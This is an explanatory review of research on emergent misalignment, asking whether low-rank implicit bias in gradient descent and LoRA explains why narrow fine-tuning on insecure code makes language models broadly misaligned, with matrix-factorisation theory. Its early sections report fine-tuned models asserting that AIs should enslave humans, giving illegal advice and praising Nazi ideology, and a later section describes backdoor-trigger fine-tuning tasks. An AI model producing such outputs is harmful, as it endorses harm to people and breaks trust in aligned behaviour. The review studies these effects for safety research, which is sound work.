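# Low-rank implicit bias as an explanation of why narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

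## What narrow fine-tuning does, and three meanings of low-rank

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that a language model shows on unrelated questions after further training on one narrow kind of bad answer. For example, a model trained on a few thousand examples of insecure code may start to recommend crimes when asked about things other than programming. One proposed explanation is low-rank implicit bias. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's weights in small steps that reduce its error on the training examples. Many different settings of the weights fit those examples equally well, and gradient descent's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some kinds of setting more than others. If this bias favours low-rank changes, which act along only a few independent directions, then training on insecure code might have to change the model along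 directions that also affect its answers on everything else.

Pretraining a language model on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an instruct model, which answers questions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it is narrow when all the examples are of one kind. People who fine-tune a model this way expect its behaviour to change on that task and hardly anywhere else.

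### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which that expectation failed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with some code, and the reply is only code, with a security hole and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks held back from training. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some asserted that AIs should enslave humans, while others gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same kind of training, the newer GPT-4.1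 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini showed almost no misalignment.

Betley and colleagues selected those eight questions, and the choice affects the rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on a separate set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues fixed in advance.

Three comparison runs help isolate which feature of the data causes this effect. One model trained on secure answers to the same 6,000 coding requests. Another trained on the same insecure code, but the user openly asked for vulnerable code, for example to teach a security course. A third learned to comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. None became similarly misaligned. The secure-code run rules out coding practice itself as the cause. The educational run is more informative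 because it changes only the apparent reason for writing the code. Betley and colleagues infer that the broad change comes from the intent implied by the training data rather than from the content alone.

That inference rests on a contrast that does not appear in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model from Alibaba, with 400 free answers per fine-tuned model to the same eight questions. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time. Their educational counterparts did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the expected pattern. With rates this low, the reversal could be noise, but the expected contrast is clear in GPT-4o and absent here, which matters for any theory that relies on the educational control.

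Several other training sets produce the same effect as insecure code. Betley and colleagues got it from number sequences generated by a model that had been instructed to be evil, after deleting that instruction from the data. They also cite work by another group in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. These advice datasets are overt, since any reader can see that the answers are harmful, whereas the insecure code is covert, since nothing in a training example signals harm and a reader has to spot the flaw.

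### Scoring an answer

A judge model, GPT-4o in the original work, reads each of these thousands of answers with its question and gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. Each score is the average of the numbers the judge might have produced, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* discards answers with coherence below 50 and counts a remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment is below 30, as its supplement explains. The coherence threshold is there because fine-tuning can damage a model, and a judge could mistake a damaged model's strange text for misalignment.

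Researchers disagree about which denominator to use for a misalignment rate. Betley and colleagues divide by the coherent answers only. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, divide by all the answers they sampled, so incoherent answers lower the rate. When they reran the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code, the same 400 answers gave a rate of 6.6% among coherent answers and 4.8% among all answers. Many of the effects in open models are only a few percentage points, so the choice of denominator matters. The rate also depends on the format of the question.

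### Base models

Post-training teaches a model to tell good conduct from bad, and narrow fine-tuning might change behaviour broadly just by switching the model from one to the other. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model with no post-training, on their insecure and secure code. The fine-tuned models answered every question with code, even the question about ruling the world, so they placed each question inside a small web application written with Flask, a Python toolkit. They also raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked the remaining answers by hand, to filter out harmless answers that merely contained insecure code.

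The base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and those trained on secure code did not. In the Flask setting, the insecure-code base models gave misaligned answers more often than their instruct counterparts. The absolute rates deserve little trust, as the researchers warn, because an answer can be both code and misaligned. For example, one model wrote a line of web code that pops up an invitation to join a cult.

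Drake and Eberstadt avoided the problem by using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, whose base version writes prose. After low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code, the base model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions in 1.84% of all answers, compared with 3.41% for the instruct model. In the Flask setting, the base model had the higher rate. Both experiments show that the effect does not require post-training, but neither settles whether post-training strengthens or weakens it.

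### The residual stream, rank and LoRA

Defining "low-rank" here requires a picture of what fine-tuning changes. All these models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack in terms of the residual stream, a long vector of numbers that the model holds for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer takes its input from this vector through a linear map, does some computation, and adds its result back through another linear map. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers, and its stream is 5,120 numbers wide. Whatever a layer adds along a direction in the stream stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

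The linear maps are matrices of weights, and fine-tuning changes their entries. Write W₀ for a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W for the same matrix afterwards. The update is the difference, ΔW = W − W₀. Like any matrix, it has a singular value decomposition, which splits it into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors v all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the vectors u. Each piece takes the component of an input x along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along u. The numbers σ are the singular values, listed in descending order, and the rank of ΔW is the number of them that are not zero. A rank-one update can therefore respond to only one direction in its input and change its output along only one line.

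Exact rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, whether it is a millionth or a hundred. Many researchers therefore report an effective rank, which is the number of pieces needed to capture, say, 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. An update with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank four, but its first piece accounts for 97% of that sum.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and sets no limit on the rank of the update. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does set one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train an added product of two thin matrices:

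W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r far smaller than d or k. The added part first reduces its input to r numbers, so the rank of BA cannot exceed r. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. LoRA is attractive because it trains far fewer numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, it trains 131,072 instead of nearly 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues justified the restriction by hypothesising that the updates a model needs when it adapts to a task have a low "intrinsic rank" anyway. For GPT-3, with a full rank of 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice.

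One can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at some layer while the model runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes one from a pair of contrasting prompts, such as one for love and one for hate, by subtracting the second prompt's activations (the numbers in the stream) from the first's. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages such differences over many pairs, which removes much of what is specific to any one prompt. The same subtraction can yield a persona direction, a direction in the stream along which the model's apparent character changes. Drake and Eberstadt compute theirs as the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned ones.

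### Three claims under one name

When people call emergent misalignment a low-rank phenomenon, they may have any of three claims in mind.

The most literal meaning is that the weight update ΔW has low rank. LoRA forces this by construction, so a low-rank update under LoRA reveals nothing about what gradient descent would do without that constraint. This matters because the original experiments had a limit of this kind built in. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a forum post by the team that ran the insecure-code experiment, reports that they trained all their open models with LoRA. They don't know what method OpenAI's service uses, but they are sure it trains only a small number of parameters.

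If training has an implicit bias toward low rank, it should appear in full fine-tuning, but the evidence there is mixed. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code. To account for 90% of the variance in ΔW, they needed a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter, even at their earliest checkpoint, after a quarter of a billion tokens. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compares two instruct models with their base versions and reports updates of full rank, or very close to it, in almost every matrix. However, this measures exact rank, which even tiny scattered changes will raise to the maximum. *Behemoth* (2026), by contrast, reports that when a small model was fully fine-tuned to make a single edit, fewer than 40 of a possible 256 dimensions captured 95% of the change.

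Training on 6,000 examples of one kind seems closer to the single edit than to 20 billion tokens of varied code, though this is only an analogy. Biderman and colleagues caution that they measured rank only for this long continued pretraining, and that shorter fine-tuning on instructions might give lower figures. They also caution that reconstructing an update may require a higher rank than producing its useful effects. They found that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of singular values. A high-rank update could therefore consist of a few directions that matter and a lot of noise.

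A different claim is that fine-tuning shifts the model's activations along the same few directions, whatever text the model is given. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) tests this directly on models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning far outside the training examples. The experiment compared the vectors that a LoRA adapter in one layer added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In almost every task, nearly all pairs among the 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so they lay roughly along a single line. The adapter had in effect become a steering vector, though possibly one whose strength depends on the text. Consistent with this, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports recovering the behaviour of a LoRA fine-tune with one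 steering vector.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the activation shifts on training prompts with those on evaluation prompts, and found that the two sets overlap to a moderate or high degree. This is a weaker result than all the shifts lying along a single line, but it is the kind of overlap one would expect if training on one topic also affected behaviour on others.

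The remaining claim is that training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice move a model along the same directions. Nadaf offers related evidence from a model not yet fine-tuned on bad data. He fed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful, and kept the four main directions of the difference. He did this separately for four unrelated domains, including code. On a scale where identical sets of directions score 1, the domains overlapped at 0.513 on average, while random directions would score about 0.0008. This shows shared structure that fine-tuning could use, but it doesn't show whether separate fine-tuning runs do use it.

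None of these claims implies another. If one training set produces the update uvᵀ and another produces wvᵀ, with u perpendicular to w, both updates have rank one and each moves the activations along one line, but the two lines share no direction. If both training sets instead produce the identity matrix as their update, the updates share every direction, but each has full rank and shifts different inputs in different directions. If all the inputs were multiples of a single vector, though, this full-rank update would move the activations along one line.

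The total shift can also span many dimensions even when the update to each matrix is low-rank. In a 48-layer model with a 5,120-dimensional residual stream, two matrices in each layer add their output to the stream. Rank-32 adapters on all of these matrices can together shift the stream along as many as 48 × 2 × 32 = 3,072 dimensions.

### The question, and three answers to it

Low-rank bias can explain emergent misalignment only if all three claims are true: something keeps the update to a low rank, the update then shifts the activations along few directions, and those directions also govern behaviour on other topics. The question is whether this chain is why narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly, or whether the broad change has another cause and low rank merely accompanies it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) call the cause contested and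 argue that existing results can't settle which account is right, because each account rests on its own combination of data, models and training set-ups.

The view closest to the low-rank explanation comes from Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI. On this view, a method with limited rank has little room to build features for the specific task, so it amplifies a misaligned persona that the model already contains and that would write insecure code anyway. A rival view, which Drake and Eberstadt attribute to Soligo and colleagues, is that the model becomes misaligned everywhere because the broad solution reaches a lower loss (the error that training reduces) than one confined to the training topic. Others attribute the breadth to pretraining, which they think has already linked many kinds of bad behaviour,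 for instance in the persona features that Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) describe in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

These views overlap, since Cundy's, like the pretraining view, needs a persona that exists before fine-tuning. They differ over rank. If a tight limit on rank causes the breadth, then raising the limit should reduce it and full fine-tuning should largely remove it, and the other two views give no reason to expect that. Cundy also mentions a looser version, in which gradient descent itself tends towards simple solutions. This version is harder to refute, because the update could stay low-rank with no limit in place. Broad misalignment under full fine-tuning would then count against the theory only if the part of the update that produces it had high rank.

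## What is proved about gradient descent and low rank

The looser version of the low-rank explanation assumes that gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions even when nothing limits the rank. Mathematicians have proved this in some cases, nearly all of them much simpler than a language model. Most of the theory concerns matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix from only some of its entries. For example, a film service might use a few ratings from each viewer to predict the rest.

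### Why a small start leads to low rank

Suppose a two-by-two matrix has 1 and 2 in its top row, and 3 and an unknown number x in its bottom row. Every value of x fits the three known entries perfectly, so the training error alone cannot determine x. The matrix has rank one if x is 6, because the bottom row is then three times the top row, and rank two otherwise.

If gradient descent adjusts the matrix's four entries directly, starting from zero, x stays at zero because the error doesn't depend on it. The trained matrix has rank two.

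We can also write the matrix as a product, W = UV, where U and V are two-by-two matrices, and have gradient descent adjust the entries of U and V instead. The product can still be any two-by-two matrix, so the factorisation does not limit the rank. Yet if U and V start out random and very small, x ends up close to 6.

The reason is that each factor controls how fast the other one grows. Let G be the gradient of the error with respect to W. When the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the factors at the rates

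dU/dt = −GVᵀ and dV/dt = −UᵀG

While both factors are tiny, they change very slowly. Growth is fastest along the direction in which the known entries are strongest, and it compounds, so the component in this direction becomes large while the other is still close to zero. The product is then nearly rank one. In this example a rank-one matrix fits all the known entries, so the error falls to zero before the other component grows much.

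Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues found the same behaviour at a larger scale in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017). They tried to reconstruct a symmetric 50 by 50 matrix of rank two from 300 random linear measurements, far fewer than its 1,275 independent entries. They used full-size factors, so many different matrices fitted the measurements. Gradient descent still recovered the original matrix well when it started near zero and took small steps.

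### How fast each singular value grows

We can calculate exactly how fast each direction grows. Let W = W_N…W₂W₁ be a product of N square matrices, which is equivalent to a neural network with N layers and no non-linear steps between them. Suppose that we know every entry of the target matrix W*, and that the error is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and W*.

Two assumptions simplify the calculation. The first is that the product W is aligned with the target W*, meaning that they have the same singular vectors, so training only has to change the singular values. The second is that the factors are balanced, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for each neighbouring pair. Factors that start near zero are approximately balanced, and gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, keeps them that way.

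Take one singular value σ of W, and let σ* be the matching singular value of W*. Because the factors are balanced, each contributes an equal share s, with σ = sᴺ. The error along this direction is ½(σ* − σ)². Its slope with respect to one factor's share is −(σ* − σ) times the product of the other N − 1 shares, so

ds/dt = s^(N−1) (σ* − σ)

Since σ = sᴺ, its rate of change is N s^(N−1) times that of s. Substituting gives

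dσ/dt = N σ^(2−2/N) (σ* − σ)

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved a more general form that requires balanced factors but not alignment. It holds for any analytic loss, including squared error on a partly known matrix. The term σ* − σ becomes −uᵀGv, the strength of the downhill gradient along σ's singular vectors u and v.

The term N σ^(2−2/N) produces the bias. With a single matrix (N = 1) it equals 1, so a singular value grows at a rate that depends only on its distance from the target. With two matrices (N = 2) it equals 2σ, so a value near zero hardly moves, however far it is from its target. As N increases, the exponent approaches 2 and small values move even more slowly relative to large ones.

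For example, let the target have singular values 4 and 1, and start both singular values of W at 0.001. With two factors the equation has the solution

σ(t) = σ* / (1 + (σ*/σ₀ − 1) e^(−2σ*t))

where σ₀ is the starting value. The larger value reaches 2, half its target, at about t = 1.04. The smaller value is then still near 0.008, and it reaches half its own target only at about t = 3.45. Without factorisation, both reach half their targets at t = 0.69. The same calculation for three factors gives a wider separation:

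| Number of factors | Time when the larger value reaches 2 | Smaller value at that time | Time when the smaller value reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.008 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 0.002 | 9.14 |

With two factors, the singular values at t = 2 are about 4.00 and 0.05, so the matrix is close to rank one. By t = 7 the smaller value has reached 0.999, and the matrix clearly has rank two. Starting both values closer to zero makes the nearly rank-one period longer. If both start at one millionth, the larger reaches half its target at about t = 1.90 and the smaller at about t = 6.91.

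The low rank in this example is only temporary, because the whole target is known and has rank two. When entries are missing, a low-rank matrix may fit all the known entries, and training can end there. Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, using full-size factors. Two, three and four factors all worked well when many entries were supplied, but with few entries, three and four factors reconstructed the missing ones much more accurately than two.

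Even when gradient descent favours low rank, the result is usually only close to low rank. In an experiment in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) on a 100 by 100 matrix of rank three, the ordinary factorisation with full-size factors gave an approximately low-rank solution. A modified factorisation, with an extra matrix between the two factors, reached rank three exactly.

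### Nuclear norm or rank?

These experiments alone do not show which property of the solution gradient descent minimises. Gunasekar and colleagues proposed that it minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm is a common substitute for rank because it is much easier to minimise and often gives the same answer.

However, the two criteria can lead to different completions, as in the two-by-two example. The completion with x = 6 has the lowest rank, but its nuclear norm is about 7.07. The completion with x = 1 has rank two and a nuclear norm of 5, the smallest possible.

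Gunasekar and colleagues considered symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, written as X = UUᵀ with a full-size U. Gradient flow starts from αX₀, where X₀ has full rank and α is a small positive number. They conjectured that if the final matrix approaches a limit as α shrinks to zero, and this limit fits the measurements exactly, then it has the smallest nuclear norm of all matrices of this kind that fit. They noted that the conjecture would also cover products of two different factors.

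The proof covers a start at α times the identity matrix with measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors, so gradient flow changes only the eigenvalues of X and keeps those eigenvectors fixed. Measurements of single entries do not generally commute, so the proof does not cover most matrix completion problems.

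Arora and colleagues doubted that the nuclear norm, or any simple norm, could describe the bias. They extended the commuting proof to three or more factors and again got the minimum nuclear norm, so that theory predicted no effect of depth, but their experiments showed a clear one. When they supplied few entries, products of two or more factors ended with a nuclear norm above the minimum and a lower effective rank, and adding factors strengthened both effects. When they supplied many entries, the matrix with the minimum nuclear norm also had the minimum rank, so those runs could not distinguish the theories. They also noted that in earlier experiments by Gunasekar and colleagues, the runs with the fewest measurements had ended above the minimum nuclear norm.

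Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, gave a case in which no norm explains the implicit regularization. The task is to fill in the top-left entry of a two-by-two matrix whose off-diagonal entries are 1 and whose bottom-right entry is 0. Any matrix that fits the known entries has determinant −1. With balanced factors, gradient flow cannot change the sign of the determinant, so a start with a positive determinant can approach a perfect fit but never reach it. As the error falls, the missing entry grows without limit and the smaller singular value shrinks towards zero. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) states that all norms go to infinity while the rank is essentially driven to its minimum. Many common random starts have a positive determinant with probability 0.5.

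*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) disproves the conjecture with a counterexample. It uses a symmetric four-by-four matrix whose upper-right block has the same form as the two-by-two example, with known entries 1, R and R and one unknown entry. For R = 100, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank two, sets the unknown entry to 1 and has a nuclear norm of 400. Gradient flow from an infinitely small initialization instead reaches a rank-one solution that sets that entry to 10,000 and has a nuclear norm of 20,002.

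Li and colleagues argued that gradient flow from a very small initialisation follows a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. The procedure starts from the zero matrix and looks for the best rank-one fit. If that fit does not minimise the loss over all ranks, the procedure adds a small component in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, then optimises again with rank two allowed. It keeps raising the permitted rank by one until it reaches a minimum of the loss. Because the procedure is greedy, it could miss the lowest-rank solution.

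The proof that gradient flow matches the greedy procedure is most complete for the rank-one phase. The loss must be smooth and convex as a function of W = UUᵀ, and the largest eigenvalue of the negative gradient at zero must be positive and strictly greater than the next. As the starting point shrinks to zero, it must also keep some component along the matching eigenvector. Gradient flow then approaches the greedy procedure's path at any fixed time, after a time shift to account for the longer wait near zero. If the loss is also analytic, the path stays bounded, and the path's end point minimises the loss, then gradient flow finishes at that rank-one solution. This applies to the small example above, where x approaches 6 as the starting point shrinks.

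The result for higher ranks also requires that gradient flow arrive near each intermediate solution with some component along the next direction of steepest descent, and that the solution be a local minimum among matrices of its rank. Li and colleagues expected this to hold in general.

Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, found that gradient descent does not always reach a solution of the lowest possible rank when filling in a matrix's missing entries. The outcome depended on whether the known entries were connected, meaning that one can get from any of them to any other by steps along shared rows and columns. In their experiments that started from small values, connected entries consistently led to a solution of the lowest possible rank, while disconnected entries generally led to neither the lowest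 rank nor the lowest nuclear norm.

One example is a three-by-three matrix with 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners, 5 in the middle and the other four entries missing. Infinitely many rank-one matrices fit it, but gradient descent ends at a rank-two matrix. The middle entry shares no row or column with the corners, so training splits into two independent problems, and gradient descent fits the corners first and then the middle. The intermediate solution, which fits only the corners, is not a local minimum among rank-one matrices, so the assumption of Li and colleagues fails.

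The nuclear-norm account still holds in a special disconnected case, where the known entries form separate blocks with no gaps inside any block. Bai and colleagues proved that gradient flow then minimises the nuclear norm, provided that the limit as the initialisation shrinks to zero exists and fits the data. Their theorem on minimum rank assumes that training finds the best solution at each rank along the way, so it does not prove that connected entries always lead to minimum rank.

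Gradient descent is biased towards low rank in these models, but it does not always find the lowest rank that fits the data. The overlap between the known data can determine the outcome, even when the factorization and the size of the initialization stay the same.

### Networks with non-linear layers

All of these results concern products of matrices, but a language model also applies non-linear functions between its layers, and much less is proved about networks that do this. In their 2026 survey *Compressive Sensing*, Chou, Maly and Rauhut write that the linear results suggest a general bias towards simple solutions in realistic non-linear networks, but that this is a conjecture and many fundamental questions about it remain open.

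The best understood non-linear case is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. When all the weights start small, the network's output is close to zero, so every neuron receives nearly the same error signal from any one training example. The neurons' input weights then turn towards a few shared directions before they grow much. If the input weights of all the neurons lie along k directions, the matrix of those weights has rank at most k.

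*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves this early alignment for a broad range of data. The proof assumes independent training points from a continuous distribution, a starting scale λ below a threshold that depends on the data, and an output weight for each neuron at least as large as its vector of input weights. A further condition excludes saddle points of the function that determines the shared directions. After a time proportional to ln(1/λ), while the weights are still small, almost every neuron either is aligned with one of these directions or no longer responds to any training point. Most of the data sets for which researchers have analysed training in full have only one or two such directions.

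Early alignment can also prevent the network from learning the task, because it can leave the neurons pointing in too few directions to fit the data. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a simple data set on which small initial weights lead gradient flow to a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes although the network has not fitted the data. This can happen even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited training time. A ReLU neuron gets no gradient from examples that leave it inactive, so the lost directions may never return.

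With all weights at zero, a deep network sits at a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes but some directions lead downhill. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied the direction that leads away from this saddle fastest. They proved that, in this direction, the weight matrices are closer to rank one in deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the gap between the largest singular value and the rest grows at least in proportion to ℓ^(1/4) once ℓ is large enough, so a layer sixteen times deeper has a guaranteed gap only twice as large.

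The early layers need not be close to rank one. Bantzis and colleagues give a data set for which the first matrix has rank two and the later ones have rank one. Their theorem describes only the fastest direction away from zero, and gradient flow may leave along a slower one. For deep ReLU networks, it remains a conjecture that training then passes a series of saddles, with the network's complexity rising at each.

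Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give one explanation of such staged learning that covers a wider range of architectures. A wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one, for example when several of its units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) have proportional weights. The narrow network's best solution is then often a saddle for the wide network. Training can approach this saddle, stay near it for a while, and leave by bringing one more unit into use.

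A solution that uses few units does not always have low-rank weights. In two-layer linear networks, differences in the strength of patterns in the data make some directions grow faster across all units, which gives low-rank weights. If all the patterns are equally strong, the network goes from the zero solution to full rank without a low-rank stage. In a simplified form of attention, random differences in the starting weights make one head grow ahead of the others, which gives sparse weights, with a few large heads and the rest near zero.

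Some non-linear networks probably don't learn in stages. Two-layer networks with the smooth activation function tanh start with nearly rank-one weights, since tanh is almost linear near zero. But this structure doesn't generally persist as the weights grow, so it doesn't necessarily lead to a sequence of saddles. The proofs about training dynamics in this work cover only two-layer networks, though simulations show similar stages in several deeper ones.

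Training can also pick up several features at once. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analysed deep networks with smooth activations and a single output, trained on a target made from several features. When the weights are near zero, the network's response grows along one input direction. That direction mixes all the features, in proportions set by the target and the data, so the network starts learning them together as it leaves the first saddle. A single dominant direction is therefore not evidence that a network has learned only one feature.

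### Four conditions behind the results

The proofs of low-rank bias assume factorised parameters, small initial weights, limited training time and gradient descent. Changing any of these can weaken or remove the bias.

- Without factorised parameters, gradient descent from zero reaches the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries among those that fit, as Gunasekar and colleagues showed. That matrix need not have low rank. Neural networks do multiply weight matrices together, even without LoRA. In preliminary experiments by Bai and colleagues, rank also rose gradually in the product of the two matrices that a transformer uses to decide which tokens attend to which.

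- The usual proofs need a small start, often an infinitely small one. Bai and colleagues trained a factorised model on a four-by-four matrix with one missing entry, which had rank three only if that entry was 1.2. Large starts almost always gave rank four. As the start shrank, so did the fourth singular value. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found one exception in linear networks: large starting weights also produced staged learning if they were already close to low rank. A small start can also be very slow. In the networks studied by Rawal and DeWeese, if four layers start at scale ε, the time to leave zero grows as 1/ε², so a start ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as long.

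- Training time has to be limited whenever the data need a higher rank in the end. Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved this for ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, a fully known symmetric target and factors that start at a small multiple of the identity matrix. They measured effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. It first drops to one, then rises through a series of plateaus. For a target with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, the plateaus are near 1, 1.5 and 1.6. If a low-rank matrix fits all the known entries, training may end there without an early stop.

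- The optimiser has to be gradient descent, usually with very small steps. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that even in ordinary least squares, methods that update one coordinate at a time or rescale the gradient may reach a different solution. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, so these theorems do not cover it.

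## The view that limited rank pushes the model to change its persona

The simplest form of the low-rank explanation needs none of these theorems, because LoRA limits the rank of the update directly. Cundy proposed it after a discussion in a reading group at FAR.AI. In his view, the model becomes misaligned because that is the most effective way for a restricted training method to make it write insecure code, not as a side effect of learning to do so.

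### Method acting

Training can lower the loss on insecure code in two ways. It can build new features for the task, such as one that recognises a database query and leaves out the check on the user's input. Security holes come in many kinds, so this probably takes many separate changes. It can also strengthen something the model has already learned, such as the persona of someone who wants to do harm. A model with this persona writes insecure code without learning anything new about code, but it also gives malicious advice about marriage and money. Cundy expects limited rank to favour the persona, and he calls this "method-acting".

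He predicted from this that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks. A very high-rank adapter should behave much like full fine-tuning, with enough room to learn the task itself, and a very low-rank adapter should be unable to learn anything new, so misalignment should be low in both cases. His own sweep showed a peak near rank 50, although the misalignment rates were only about 2%.

The fall in misalignment at high rank follows from the hypothesis, but the low rates at very low rank do not. If the persona is already in the model, strengthening it may take only one direction, which a rank-one adapter can provide. A persona theory could therefore just as well predict that misalignment is highest at rank one. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, a rank-one adapter on one matrix of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, trained on insecure code, made the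 model describe its own code as insecure in 85% of test answers. Much larger adapters in every layer gave 82%. Describing one's code as insecure is not the same as being misaligned, but the result shows that very low rank need not prevent learning.

Cundy's argument also assumes that a heavily restricted method can only strengthen what the model already has. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, make the same assumption about an even more restricted method, which trains one vector per layer and adds it to the residual stream. They froze the original weights and trained the vectors on maths problems by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.63% to 73.84%, while training all the weights brought it to 78.91%. This result fits the assumption but doesn't prove it, because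 the experiment doesn't rule out new features.

The same experiments suggest that a low rank may not restrict training much. Rank-four LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps between vectors and full training. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on harder problems and tested on GSM8K, scored 76.41% with vectors, 81.88% with LoRA and 82.56% with full training. If four directions per matrix are nearly enough for maths, it isn't obvious that 32 are too few for insecure code.

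### Adapters that act as steering vectors

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* provides better support, because the LoRA adapters it studied added nearly parallel vectors. Wang, Engels and colleagues used rank-64 LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on tasks whose training examples each imply a fact without stating it. They then tested whether the model could use that fact elsewhere.

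In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option (or always the safe one) and was then asked about its attitude to risk. In another, it learned to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger, and was then asked whether it had such a hidden trigger, known as a backdoor. In the other two tasks, the model was given facts about a city or a numerical function under a code name and had to work out which city or function it was.

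Single-layer adapters did as well as or better than all-layer adapters on every task except the backdoor task, where both failed the test. On the city and function tasks, the all-layer adapters had negligible success, possibly because they overfitted the training examples. This is consistent with the constraint hypothesis, since the models with more capacity to fit the examples generalised less to other questions.

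If an adapter only adds one vector, that vector should be able to replace it. Wang, Engels and colleagues averaged the vectors that an adapter added and used the result to steer the original model. This worked on the function task, though less reliably than the adapter. They also trained steering vectors without an adapter, and these matched or beat LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks. For the model trained to play safe, the words closest to the averaged vector included "cautious" and "lowering". The vectors for the other tasks had no such readable meaning.

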